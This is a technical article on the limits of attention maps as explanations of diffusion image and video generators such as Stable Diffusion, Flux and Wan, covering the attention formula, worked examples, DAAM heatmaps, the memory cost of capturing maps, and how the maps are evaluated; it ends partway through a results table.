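# Limits of attention maps as explanations of image and video generators

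## What an attention map is and what it is used to explain

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in repeated passes, guided by a written description called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's Imagen work this way, as do video generators such as the open-source Wan. All of them contain attention layers, which compute how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. An attention map is a heatmap of those weights for a single word, usually laid over the finished image. The map for "cat", for example, tends to be brightest over the cat. Researchers, auditors and artists use these maps to explain what the model did, but how well the maps explain it depends on what the weights represent in the model's computation.

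### From prompt to picture

Generation begins with a text encoder, a language model such as CLIP or T5. The encoder receives the prompt as tokens, each a word or part of a word, along with special tokens that mark the prompt's start and end and pad it to a fixed length. For each token, it returns a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The vector for "ball" in "a cat with a ball" therefore contains some information about the cat. Han, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* that even padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own, take on the prompt's general meaning during encoding.

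The picture starts as a latent, a compressed grid of numbers much smaller than the final image. At first the latent holds only noise. A number called the seed fixes that noise, so anyone with the same seed, prompt and settings can repeat a generation. A denoising network then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method of summing a word's attention maps into one, used 30 of these steps per image. The denoising network in earlier Stable Diffusion models is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent and enlarges it again. Flux, Stable Diffusion 3 and Wan use a diffusion transformer, a stack of transformer blocks. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels.

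The prompt influences the picture during the denoising steps, mostly through attention. In Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, a single vector for the whole prompt also adjusts the network's layers directly, as *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) describes. Attention maps do not show the effect of this vector.

### The formula, and a case small enough to work by hand

In cross-attention, each position of the latent takes in information from the prompt's tokens. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, give the computation as

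$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q holds one query vector per latent position, which the network computes from the position's current contents. K and V hold one key vector and one value vector per token, both computed from the text encoder's output. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score, which is high when the two are similar. The number d is how many entries each query or key has, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing as d grows. The softmax takes the exponential of each score at a position and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials there. The result is a table of weights with a row for every latent position and a column for every token. Multiplying the table by V gives each position a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which the layer uses to update the position.

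Each row of the table sums to 1, a constraint that *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) states for cross-attention in general. A word can therefore gain weight at a position only if another token loses weight there. A word's attention map is one column of the table, and the sum of a column is not fixed. The map for "cat" shows the share of each position's attention that goes to "cat".

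Suppose a latent has two positions and a prompt has three tokens: the start token, "cat" and "ball". If the scores at position 1 are 2.77, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials are about 16, 3 and 1. These add up to 20, so the weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. At position 2, the scores for "cat" and "ball" are swapped.

| | Start token | "cat" | "ball" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
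| Position 2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 |

The map for "cat" is the column of weights 0.15 at position 1 and 0.05 at position 2. If a plotting program scales its colours to the column's range, position 1 appears bright and position 2 dark, so the viewer sees a cat at position 1. The plot doesn't show that the start token receives 80% of the weight at both positions.

Now bring in the value vectors, which the map leaves out. Let them be (0.1, 0.1) for the start token, (4, 0) for "cat" and (0, 4) for "ball". Position 1 then receives

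0.80 × (0.1, 0.1) + 0.15 × (4, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 4) = (0.68, 0.28).

The start token supplies (0.08, 0.08) of that total and "cat" supplies (0.60, 0). Setting the start token's value vector to zero changes the total only slightly, to (0.60, 0.20). Zeroing the value vector of "cat" changes it much more, to (0.08, 0.28), even though "cat" has less than a fifth of the start token's weight.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) made this argument for language models and measured the effect in BERT. BERT's separator tokens had very large weights, but they contributed little once the researchers multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applied to. Weight and length were negatively correlated, with a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion models that generate text, gives the general reason.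 The output of an attention head can never be longer than the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths, so a position that puts most of its attention weight on short vectors stays nearly the same.

The start token's content adds almost nothing, but its weight reduces the weights of the other tokens. Removing it from the softmax raises the weights for "cat" and "ball" at position 1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The position then receives (3, 1), more than four times the original amount.

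The 80% in the example is realistic. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) reports that the start token receives more than 80% of the attention at every denoising step when the model generates an image it has not memorised. The model's text encoder reads from left to right, so the start token, which comes before every word, cannot carry any of the prompt's meaning.

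The direction of a value vector matters as well as its length, because a vector that points against the sum of the others cancels part of that sum, whatever its weight. *Contribution Weights* (2026) states that treating weights alone as contributions assumes that all the value vectors have about the same length and point the same way as the output.

In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the most heavily attended positions contribute to the output of two current image generators, the diffusion transformers FLUX.1 and Z-Image. They picked the 50 heads with the most concentrated attention (a head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a layer) and set the value vectors of the positions receiving the most attention to zero. Averaged over four measures of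 prompt match and image quality, scores fell by 0.71% in FLUX.1 and 0.58% in Z-Image. Removing the same heads entirely lowered them by 4.19% and 2.36%. Many of the heavily attended positions were structural, such as the border between text and image or a corner of the picture, so the result applies more to such positions than to nouns like "cat". *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a compatible result for Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL. Suppressing the token with the most attention left the match to the prompt intact, but it changed how the images looked about six times as much as masking random tokens did.

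### Cross-attention, self-attention and joint attention

A cross-attention map records where a word's content enters the latent, but that content may end up elsewhere. U-Nets and Wan have self-attention layers as well as cross-attention layers. Self-attention uses the same formula, but the queries, keys and values all come from the latent, so its positions take in information from one another. Content that enters from "cat" at one position can therefore move to another position where "cat" has hardly any cross-attention weight.

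Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 merge self-attention and cross-attention into joint attention. As Helbling and colleagues describe it, a single softmax covers both text tokens and image positions. The row for an image position still sums to 1, but that total is now split between the words and the other image positions. A map for "cat" can therefore fade at a position merely because that position attends more to other image positions.

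In Flux, each joint-attention layer also updates the text tokens along with the image, whereas in a U-Net the encoder's output for "cat" stays the same throughout the network. By a late layer in Flux, the column labelled "cat" belongs to a vector that contains some information from the image. Imagen, the model behind Prompt-to-Prompt, already combined text and image in some layers by appending the prompt to the keys and values of self-attention.

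### What people claim from a map

When the attention map for the word "cat" highlights a region, a reader may conclude that the cat is there. This is a claim about location, and the reader can check it by outlining the cat in the finished image and comparing the outline with the map. A reader may also conclude that the word "cat" produced the region. This is a claim about influence, and testing it requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the prompt or the network. For example, one can remove the word or alter its value vector, keep the seed, and see whether the region changes while the rest of the image stays the same. The most ambitious conclusion is that the map shows why the model made this image and no other. The map can't show this because it is a column of weights and contains no information about the seed, the text encoder, the self-attention layers or whatever the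 model learned in training, all of which a full explanation would have to cover.

A word's attention weight can be high at a position without the word influencing what appears there, because the query at each position depends on what that position already holds. A high weight for "cat" may arise because the word is turning the region into a cat, or because the region already looks like a cat, whatever the cause, and the map looks the same in both cases.

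Writers move easily between different claims about what attention maps show. *Attention of a Kiss* (Cole and Grierson, 2025; since revised) describes a tool that lets artists view the maps inside Wan. Within one paragraph, it moves from a token's influence on a region, to tracing words to regions, to the model's "internal reasoning process". Tang and colleagues ask which parts of an image each word influences most, but their tests assess location and whether the map looks right. They compare the maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects and ask human raters how well the highlighting reflects the word. They draw the suitably modest conclusion from the ratings that the method gives "plausible maps".

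*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. For an image generator, a faithful explanation matches what caused the image. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and the paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because nobody has a reason to doubt it. Researchers on language models had already argued over whether attention weights can be faithful explanations before anyone drew attention maps for Stable Diffusion. The risk of mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one is arguably greater with images, because a bright patch on a cat is convincing at a glance.

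### Why the maps caught on

Much of the maps' reputation goes back to Prompt-to-Prompt, the editing method of Hertz and colleagues. *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025), a survey, credits it with pioneering control through cross-attention maps. Changing one word of a prompt tends to change the whole picture, even with the same seed. To prevent this, the method runs the original and edited prompts side by side and, at each denoising step, replaces the edited prompt's attention weights (the softmax term) with the original's while keeping the edited prompt's value vectors (V). Because the weights supply the arrangement and the values supply the content, a lemon cake could be turned into another kind of cake with the same layout.

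The researchers also used the method when a user added words to the prompt, copying the old weights only for the words that both prompts shared. They made "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy by multiplying the weights of "fluffy" by a factor between −2 and 2. Copying the map of "butterfly" alone kept the butterfly while its surroundings changed. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt but copied the weights through all the steps, the picture still showed a bicycle.

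These interventions show that the weights help determine the layout, which is stronger evidence about cause than any overlap between a heatmap and an object. That evidence does not fully apply to the heatmap a person looks at. Hertz and colleagues averaged the maps only for display, while their method kept every head's map separate and used the full set of weights to control the layout.

Researchers also adopted attention maps because they were convenient. Tang and colleagues considered other ways of attributing regions to words but rejected them, because gradient methods needed a backward pass through the network for every pixel at every step, and small changes to the input gave very different images. Attention weights already lie between 0 and 1 and correspond to positions on the image grid. Cole and Grierson think the maps are prominent because people can read them, not necessarily because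 attention is the most important element of the model. Other researchers use the maps as a diagnostic. For the prompt "a black car and a white clock", Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2024), in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*, expect the maps for "black" and "car" to cover the same region and those for "car" and "clock" to cover separate regions.

Attention maps were later used in audits of social bias. For *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) generated images from sets of three prompts, using the same seed within each set. The prompts in a set differed only in whether the words for the person were neutral, feminine or masculine. Captions from COCO, a standard image dataset, gave 51,219 of these sets. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, images from neutral prompts resembled the masculine ones more than the feminine ones. For example, with version 1.4 and prompts from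 a smaller caption set, the final latents from neutral prompts had an average similarity of 0.798 to their masculine counterparts and 0.770 to their feminine counterparts. The objects around the person also differed.

All of that comes from changing a word and comparing the results, without using attention maps. Wu and colleagues used the maps to study how each object got into the picture. They cut each word's map off at a threshold to get a mask. If the mask covered enough of an object, they called the object "guided" by the prompt, and otherwise "independent". For the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime", a basket counts as guided although no word names it, and the park in the image counts as independent although the prompt names it. Gender differences appeared consistently among objects the prompt didn't name, whether guided or independent.

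The labels "guided" and "independent" are claims about influence, but they are inferred from the overlap between an object and an attention mask. Deleting "park" and generating again with the same seed would test whether the park in the image is really independent of the word. The measure divides the covered part of the object by the object's size and doesn't penalize large masks, so a diffuse map that spreads over most of the image makes nearly everything "guided". The study's human check tested the object detector, which agreed with people on the presence of 227 of 346 nouns in 100 prompts, but it did not test the labels. A developer can rely on the prompt comparisons to learn whether the model treats "woman" and "man" differently, but has much weaker grounds for deciding which word caused an apron to appear.

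Cole and Grierson found that some of their maps were noisy or unintelligible, especially for abstract words, and that the maps of several words overlapped in longer prompts. The maps also left out composition and temporal dynamics, and producing them took a lot of GPU memory and storage. Cole and Grierson advise treating the maps as interpretive tools rather than full explanations. They base this advice on four prompts, with two seeds each, in one small version of Wan.

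## Capturing the maps: procedure, memory and storage

Each layer of an image or video generator computes its attention weights, uses them once and discards them, so anyone who wants an attention map has to add code that saves the weights while the model runs.

### Which generators allow it

That code has to run inside the network, so capture is possible only with "open weights" models, whose developers have published the trained parameters. (These parameters stay fixed after training, whereas attention weights change with every prompt and step.) In 2022, Tang and colleagues pointed out that Google and OpenAI had withheld Imagen and DALL-E 2 from the public, which prevented this kind of analysis. They studied Stable Diffusion because Stability AI had released it.

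There are now more generators to choose from. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) lists Wan 2.1 and 2.2, LongCat-Video, SkyReels-V2, LTX-2 and CogVideoX as open-source video models as of January 2026. DeepBeepMeep, who develops a program for running generators on modest graphics cards, also lists Hunyuan Video, Flux 1 and 2, Qwen and Z-Image.

A generator offered only as an online service gives the user pixels and nothing from inside the network. The user can still change a word in the prompt and compare the results, although the comparison is weaker if the service does not let them fix the seed. A map from Wan can't replace the missing one, because it describes Wan's parameters, not the closed model's. Even with an open model, the usual software may hide the layers. Cole and Grierson note that ComfyUI, a popular program for building generation pipelines, packs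 the whole denoising process into one "sampler" block that shows only a progress bar.

### From layer to heatmap

The first step is to wrap the attention layers, which means replacing each layer's attention code with a version that does the same calculation and also saves the softmax output. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models, makes this fairly easy. It keeps the attention code in a separate component called a processor, and PyTorch, which Diffusers runs on, documents a method for swapping processors. Cole and Grierson wrote a Python wrapper for Wan that intercepts every cross-attention computation during generation and copies the weights to local memory.

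The wrapper has to distinguish between two passes through the network. Most text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance, in which the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference between the estimates. Each pass has its own attention map (*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, 2026), and a map for "cat" has to come from the pass with the prompt. The pass without the prompt also affects the picture, but saving its weights too would double every total below.

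The user then chooses which tokens to track. Cole and Grierson did this before generation to save GPU memory and disk space. They describe the stored data as an array with five dimensions: denoising step, layer, head, token and latent position. The last dimension is a flat list, so the program has to reshape it into a grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reshapes a list of 4,096 weights from one layer of SDXL into a 64 × 64 grid and enlarges it to 1024 × 1024 pixels. Each weight therefore covers 16 × 16 pixels, and any finer detail in the heatmap comes from the enlargement.

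For video, the grid also has a time dimension. Cole and Grierson enlarge their maps by 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction, the factors by which Wan compresses a video into a latent. According to the model's technical report, *Wan* (2025), the transformer then groups the latent into 2 × 2 patches, so there is one attention weight for every 16 × 16 pixels. The spatial factor should therefore be 16, unless an earlier part of the tool already doubles the grid.

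Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 need one more operation, because their joint attention puts image and text in a single table. If the image has h × w positions and the prompt has c tokens, the table has h × w + c rows and the same number of columns. *Asynchronous Denoising Diffusion Models for Aligning Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) obtains the maps by extracting the block whose rows are image positions and whose columns are text tokens.

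### Why fast attention code leaves nothing to save

The wrapper can save the weights only if they exist in memory, and in current software they usually don't. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) traced much of the time attention takes to traffic between two kinds of memory on a graphics processor. On Nvidia's A100, the main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and transfers up to 2 TB per second. The on-chip memory transfers about 19 TB per second but holds only 192 KB for each of the 108 processing units. Standard attention code writes the full table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the table of weights, and reads that back to multiply it by the value vectors. FlashAttention works through the keys and values in blocks that fit on the chip and writes only the finished result to main memory.

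The difficulty is that the softmax divides by a sum over all tokens, and after one block that sum is incomplete. FlashAttention keeps a running sum and corrects the earlier result as the sum grows. Take position 1 in the earlier example, where the exponentials for the start token, "cat" and "ball" were 16, 3 and 1. Suppose the first block contains the start token and "cat". The sum so far is 19, and the partial output is

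[16 × (0.1, 0.1) + 3 × (4, 0)] / 19 ≈ (0.72, 0.08).

The second block contains "ball" and raises the sum to 20. The code multiplies the partial output by 19/20 and adds 1/20 × (0, 4), which gives (0.68, 0.28), the same result as with the full table. The code never computes the weight of 0.15 for "cat", so a wrapper cannot copy it.

In a test on GPT-2, a language model, this method reduced main memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although it did slightly more arithmetic. Image generation software also uses this approach. Diffusers uses PyTorch's built-in attention function by default when PyTorch 2.0 is present, according to Hugging Face's *Attention Processor*. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists FlashAttention and several relatives as options, with a plain "math" version as the fallback. For SGLang, a program for serving models, the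 documentation page *Attention Backends* lists FlashAttention as the first choice on Nvidia hardware.

Capturing the maps therefore means either computing the weights a second time or replacing the fast code with slow code. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) takes the first approach in a safety filter for robots, because slow attention would have delayed the robot's movements. The filter leaves the fast code alone and saves only the inputs to each attention layer. It then uses them to recompute the weights for one head in one layer, and only for the rows and columns it needs.

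A program could recover the map of a single word with even less computation. FlashAttention keeps a normalising value for each row, as *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) explains, and this value is equivalent to the final sum. The program would only need to compute the exponential of the score for "cat" at each position and divide it by that position's sum. In the example, this gives 3/20 = 0.15. This saves the most computation in joint attention, where a row has thousands of entries.

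Recomputed weights can differ from the ones the model used. One option in Diffusers, SageAttention, rounds the queries and keys to 8-bit integers for speed, so a wrapper that repeats the calculation at higher precision gets slightly different weights. The difference should rarely be visible in a heatmap, but a careful study would use the same attention code for generation and capture.

### How much data a full capture produces

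The size of a full capture is

$$\text{steps} \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{positions} \times \text{bytes per weight}$$

Half precision, a common number format for running these models, uses 2 bytes per weight. The number of positions differs between layers in a U-Net, so the calculation has to be done for each layer and the results added up.

*P+* (2023) gives the layout for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of its 16 cross-attention layers, five work on a 64 × 64 grid, five on 32 × 32, five on 16 × 16 and one on 8 × 8. A configuration file for version 1 from Hugging Face agrees for the half of the network that shrinks the latent: three blocks with cross-attention, two layers in each. *BK-SDM* (2023) puts the number of heads at 8 in every layer, which makes 128 in all, and the number of tokens at 77. (The configuration file labels the same 8 as a head's dimension,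 and anyone who takes the label literally will get the wrong number of heads.) The positions add up to

5 × (4,096 + 1,024 + 256) + 64 = 26,944.

Multiplying by 8 heads and 77 tokens gives about 16.6 million weights per step. At 2 bytes per weight, 30 steps take up 1.0 GB. Stable Diffusion 2, which Tang and colleagues used, has 5, 10 or 20 heads per layer and needs about 0.83 GB.

Attention maps for video take up far more space. Wan-AI's model page, *Wan2.1*, lists 30 layers and 12 heads for the version with 1.3 billion parameters. The technical report gives 512 text tokens, about 50 steps and a formula for the number of positions. A five-second video at 832 × 480 pixels has 81 frames, which Wan compresses to 21, so each map has 21 × 30 × 52 = 32,760 positions. The attention weights for one video total about 604 GB. Those from a single step take up 12 GB, more than the 8.19 GB of GPU memory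 that Wan-AI says the model needs to run. A wrapper that keeps everything on the graphics card will therefore crash many machines within the first step. Moving each layer's attention weights to ordinary memory or to disk can prevent this.

In a joint-attention model of roughly Flux's size, the block of the attention table that links image to text takes up 54 GB across 18 layers and 30 steps. This assumes a 64 × 64 image grid, 512 text tokens and 24 heads per layer. The 18 layers are the ones that Helbling and colleagues count in Flux as processing text and image in separate streams. Flux also has single-stream layers, which would add to the total.

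| | Stable Diffusion v1 | Wan 2.1 1.3B | Joint attention, assumed sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Heads over all layers | 128 | 360 | 432 |
| Text tokens | 77 | 512 | 512 |
| Positions per map | 64 to 4,096 | 32,760 | 4,096 |
| Image-to-text weights, all tokens | 1.0 GB | 604 GB | 54 GB |
| Image-to-text weights, one token | 13 MB | 1.2 GB | 106 MB |
| Image-to-image weights | 43 GB | 39 TB | 435 GB |

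The sizes in the table are calculated from the formula and cover only the pass with the prompt. The last row covers the weights between latent positions, which a researcher would need to follow the content of "cat" after it entered the latent. The number of these weights grows with the square of the number of positions, so doubling the length of a video roughly quadruples it.

### What Cole and Grierson collected

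Cole and Grierson used the same 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, where each token has 30 × 12 = 360 maps per step. They generated eight videos from four prompts with two seeds each, using 15 steps. Each video had 41 frames at 848 × 484 pixels. From these eight videos they produced 93,840 attention videos.

The total is easy to account for. Over 15 steps, a token has 15 × 360 = 5,400 maps from individual heads. The tool also averages the heads within each layer, which adds 15 × 30 = 450 maps, and averages everything within each step, which adds 15 more. By arithmetic,

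16 × (5,400 + 450 + 15) = 93,840.

The 16 would be eight tracked words across the four prompts, each generated with two seeds.

Most of this volume comes from the way the tool stores the maps. A map from one of these runs has about 17,500 weights (taking the height as 480 pixels, a multiple of 16), so the head-level weights for all 16 cases fit into about 3 GB. Enlarging a map to the size of the output turns it into a video of 16.7 million pixels. At one byte per pixel, the whole collection would take up about 1.6 TB before video compression, with no more information than the original 3 GB. That much storage may be reasonable for an artist who wants the videos as raw material, but a researcher would do better to store the weights and enlarge a map only to view it.

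### What each economy gives up

Tracking only chosen tokens made the study feasible, since maps for all 512 tokens over the eight runs would have taken up about 774 GB. But a record of one token doesn't show where the rest of the attention weight at each position went. If the map for "cat" fades between two steps, nobody can tell later whether the start token, the padding or another word gained the difference. Cole and Grierson tracked the main nouns and actions, so their data can't show whether "black" in "a cute black cat" covered the same region as "cat".

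A program can also add each new map to a running total and then discard the map. This suits DAAM, which sums over heads, layers and steps. For Stable Diffusion v1, one 64 × 64 total for each of the 77 tokens takes up 0.6 MB instead of 1 GB. However, the totals cannot show which head, layer or step produced a bright patch. A faint patch might come from weak attention in all the heads or from strong attention in two of them. Storing only totals also rules out interventions like Prompt-to-Prompt's, which need each head's separate weights.

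Using fewer steps reduces both the data and the waiting time, but each step then removes more noise, so the same seed can lead to a different video. Maps from a 15-step run therefore describe the 15-step video and do not establish how the model makes the 50-step one. Saving the maps at every fifth step of a full run avoids this problem, but a sudden change in a map can then be dated only to within five steps.

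Some steps may have no attention weights to save. Wan's developers compute attention only every few steps and reuse the output in between, because outputs at different steps are similar. This speeds up generation by a factor of 1.62. When capturing maps from such a pipeline, it is best to turn off reuse, or at least mark the reused steps as missing.

If the maps are computed in advance, users don't have to wait for them. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) recorded maps offline by step, layer and head for a fixed set of prompts, and accepted that users could not freely edit those prompts. Users can compare the recorded maps, but they can't delete a word to see whether the object it names disappears.

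### Which costs would remain with better equipment

Memory and storage are mostly an engineering problem. A researcher with an open model can repeat a run from the same seed and capture whatever the first run did not save. Wan-AI reports that generating a five-second video takes about four minutes on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Repeating a run is therefore often more practical than storing all the attention weights, provided that the researcher has recorded the seed, settings and software version.

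Storing the queries instead of the maps would also save space. Each head in Wan's smaller model has a query of 1,536 / 12 = 128 numbers for each position, compared with 512 attention weights. The queries would take up 151 GB instead of 604 GB, and a program could compute any word's map from them later. For language models, the system in *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) compresses attention maps and stores them in blocks, because the full maps are too large to keep.

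Saving value vectors would take almost no extra storage. Wan's text tokens do not change from step to step, so each layer needs only one copy of their value vectors for the whole run, or about 47 MB for all 30 layers. With these vectors, a researcher could multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT. The array that Cole and Grierson describe omits them. The small amount of storage saved does not justify this, and the vectors matter more to an explanation than most of the data that is stored.

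The weights between latent positions are harder to handle. Those for one short video take up 39 TB, more than most researchers can store, and recomputing them on demand requires knowing beforehand which positions matter. With a closed model, researchers cannot capture the maps unless the owner gives them access, whatever equipment they have.

Viewing time is also a limit. Watching all 93,840 attention videos once at Wan's usual 16 frames per second would take about 67 hours, though they come from only eight generated clips of under three seconds each. The 5,400 head-level maps for one word in one clip would take almost four hours. Even with enough storage for every map, researchers have to combine the maps before they can read them.

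## Making one map per word, and why many come out noisy

A 30-step run of Stable Diffusion v1 produces 3,840 maps for every token, one for each attention head at each step. The best-known way of combining them is DAAM (Diffusion Attentive Attribution Maps), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2022.

### How DAAM combines the maps

DAAM first enlarges every map to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with a smooth curve through the old values. It then adds the enlarged maps together. With one index for all the layers, the heatmap for word k is

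$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{h}\tilde{F}_{t,i,h,k}[x,y]$$

Here t is the denoising step, i is the layer, h is the head, and F̃ is the enlarged map. Some later papers describe DAAM as an average instead of a sum, but dividing by the number of maps only rescales the values and doesn't change the pattern.

To compare the heatmap with an outline, DAAM turns it into a mask, which either includes or excludes each pixel:

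$$M_k[x,y] = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D_k[x,y] \ge \tau \cdot \max D_k, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The threshold τ is a fraction of the heatmap's highest value. Suppose the sums at four pixels are 60, 27, 20 and 10. With τ = 0.4 the cut-off is 24, so the mask includes the first two pixels. With τ = 0.5 the cut-off rises to 30 and only the first pixel remains.

The cut-off depends only on each word's own maximum, so every word gets a mask. If the image generated from "a cat with a ball" has no ball, DAAM still marks a region for "ball".

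### The segmentation test

Tang and colleagues tested the masks on 200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. They made half from COCO captions and half from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random, to test the method on improbable scenes. Two annotators used Photoshop to outline by hand the objects in each picture that matched a countable noun in its caption. The score was the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area a mask and an outline share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all pairs.

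For nouns among COCO's 80 object classes in the ordinary captions, DAAM scored an IoU of 64.8 out of 100 at τ = 0.4. If a mask and an outline have equal areas, that score means that about 79% of the mask lies on the object. Mask2Former, a segmentation model trained on COCO's outlines, scored 84.0. A mask of the whole image scored 20.4, so the average object covered about a fifth of the picture.

When the test included nouns outside the 80 classes, DAAM scored 60.7. Mask2Former scored 32.5 because it can label only those classes. CLIPSeg, which accepts any noun and also learned from outlines, scored 71.6. On the swapped captions, DAAM scored 60.8 for the 80 classes. It scored far higher than STEGO, which learns without outlines and got 35.8 on the ordinary captions. Tang and colleagues say this is probably because DAAM had the nouns from the prompt and STEGO did not.

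This was a good result for 2022, since nobody had trained Stable Diffusion to outline anything. It shows that the summed weights for a concrete noun usually fall on the object the noun names. The threshold matters only moderately. Of the three values tested, 0.4 was the best in three of the four comparisons, and raising it to 0.5 lowered the score by about 3 to 6 points.

The test leaves out the cases where a map is most likely to mislead. The annotators outlined only nouns that appeared in the picture, so the score does not cover maps for missing objects or for words like "romantic" and "quickly", which have no outline. The score also measures only how well a map locates an object. Helbling and colleagues later ran DAAM on photographs of real objects, which they encoded as latents and covered with noise before passing them through the network. With SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model,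 DAAM scored 64.56 on those photographs. No prompt had any part in making the objects in them, so a good segmentation score does not show that a word influenced the image.

### The ratings, and the words that dropped out

It makes little sense to outline "running" in an image, so Tang and colleagues also asked people to judge the maps. They took 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech in COCO captions and generated an image and a heatmap for each word. Three raters per word scored how well the highlighting reflected the word, from "bad" to "excellent". Raters could instead say that the image was too poor or the word too abstract.

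The researchers removed an example if any of the three raters called its word too abstract. Only six parts of speech had enough examples left. The raters scored maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" or slightly above it, and maps for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Over 90% of the ratings in the first group and over 80% in the second were "fair" or better.

The ratings are averaged only over words that all three raters thought they could see. This filter was reasonable, because nobody can say where "the" should be in a picture, but it removed most prepositions, conjunctions, articles and punctuation. A reader who opens the map of every word in a prompt will see the maps for those too.

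The raters also knew the word before they judged the map, and the study includes no ratings for a control, such as the map of a different word from the same prompt. Without one, it is hard to tell how many of the "good" ratings would also have gone to any patch that covers the main subject. Tang and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the map for "quickly" in their example could pass as a map for "running". They say they wanted to show plausibility, not to rank the maps.

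### Coarse layers and fine layers

Some of the blur in a DAAM heatmap comes from coarse attention grids. Six of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion v1 use a 16 × 16 or 8 × 8 grid, so each weight covers a square 32 or 64 pixels wide in a 512-pixel-wide image. A small ball can fit inside one square, and enlarging the map then spreads that square's weight into a soft patch wider than the ball. DAAM adds these maps to the sharper ones at full strength.

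The fine layers are noisy too, so leaving out the coarse layers doesn't fix the problem alone. In *Expressive Image Generation and Editing with Rich Text*, an extended version of a 2023 paper, Ge, Park and colleagues needed to find each word's region to recolour or restyle it. Working with Stable Diffusion 1.5, they discarded the maps from the highest-resolution blocks because these were "often noisy". They also discarded those from the first quarter of the noise schedule, when the latent is almost entirely noise.

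Tang and colleagues had found the opposite when they built DAAM from only some of the layers or steps. Every layer and step seemed to improve the segmentation score. The two results are compatible because the methods get an object's edges from different sources. DAAM has to get them from cross-attention, and even noisy fine layers contain some information about edges. Ge and colleagues got them from self-attention. They averaged the weights between latent positions, grouped positions that attended strongly to one another into 15 segments, and used cross-attention only to decide which word each segment belonged to. Their regions are cleaner than DAAM's, but the clean edges come from how parts of the picture relate to one another, not from the word.

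### Averaging heads that do different things

Cole and Grierson looked at individual heads in Wan and saw that some focused on the foreground object and others on the background. Many stayed faint or entirely flat throughout the generation. Summing over all the heads mixes these patterns together.

Even heads with flat maps can ruin a mask when their weights are added to the others. Suppose one head gives "cat" a weight of 0.40 on the cat and 0 elsewhere, and two flat heads each give it 0.10 everywhere. The sums are 0.60 on the cat and 0.20 elsewhere. At τ = 0.4 the cut-off is 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24, so the mask contains only the cat. Adding a third flat head raises the sums to 0.70 and 0.30 and the cut-off to 0.28, so the mask covers the whole picture, although the first head's weights have not changed.

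One way to reduce the noise is to use only the heads that respond to the kind of thing the word names. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads. To score the heads, they used a list of 34 concepts, such as "Animals", with ten words for each. While the model generated random images, they took one word per concept and computed how strongly each head's queries matched it. At every step, each head got a point for the concept with the highest average weight. For "Animals", they then averaged the maps as in DAAM, but used only the 30 heads with the most points for that concept.

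They tested the method on 100 images, ten for each of ten animals, generated from prompts of the form "photo of a bear". The outlines came from another model, Grounded-SAM, not from people.

| Threshold | All 128 heads (DAAM) | Top 20 heads | Top 30 heads | Top 40 heads | 30 least relevant heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7490 | 0.7436 | 0.7698 | 0.7669 | 0.6654 |
| 0.4 | 0.7540 | 0.7001 | 0.7765 | 0.7412 | 0.6172 |
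| 0.5 | 0.6261 | 0.5386 | 0.6785 | 0.6315 | 0.4649 |

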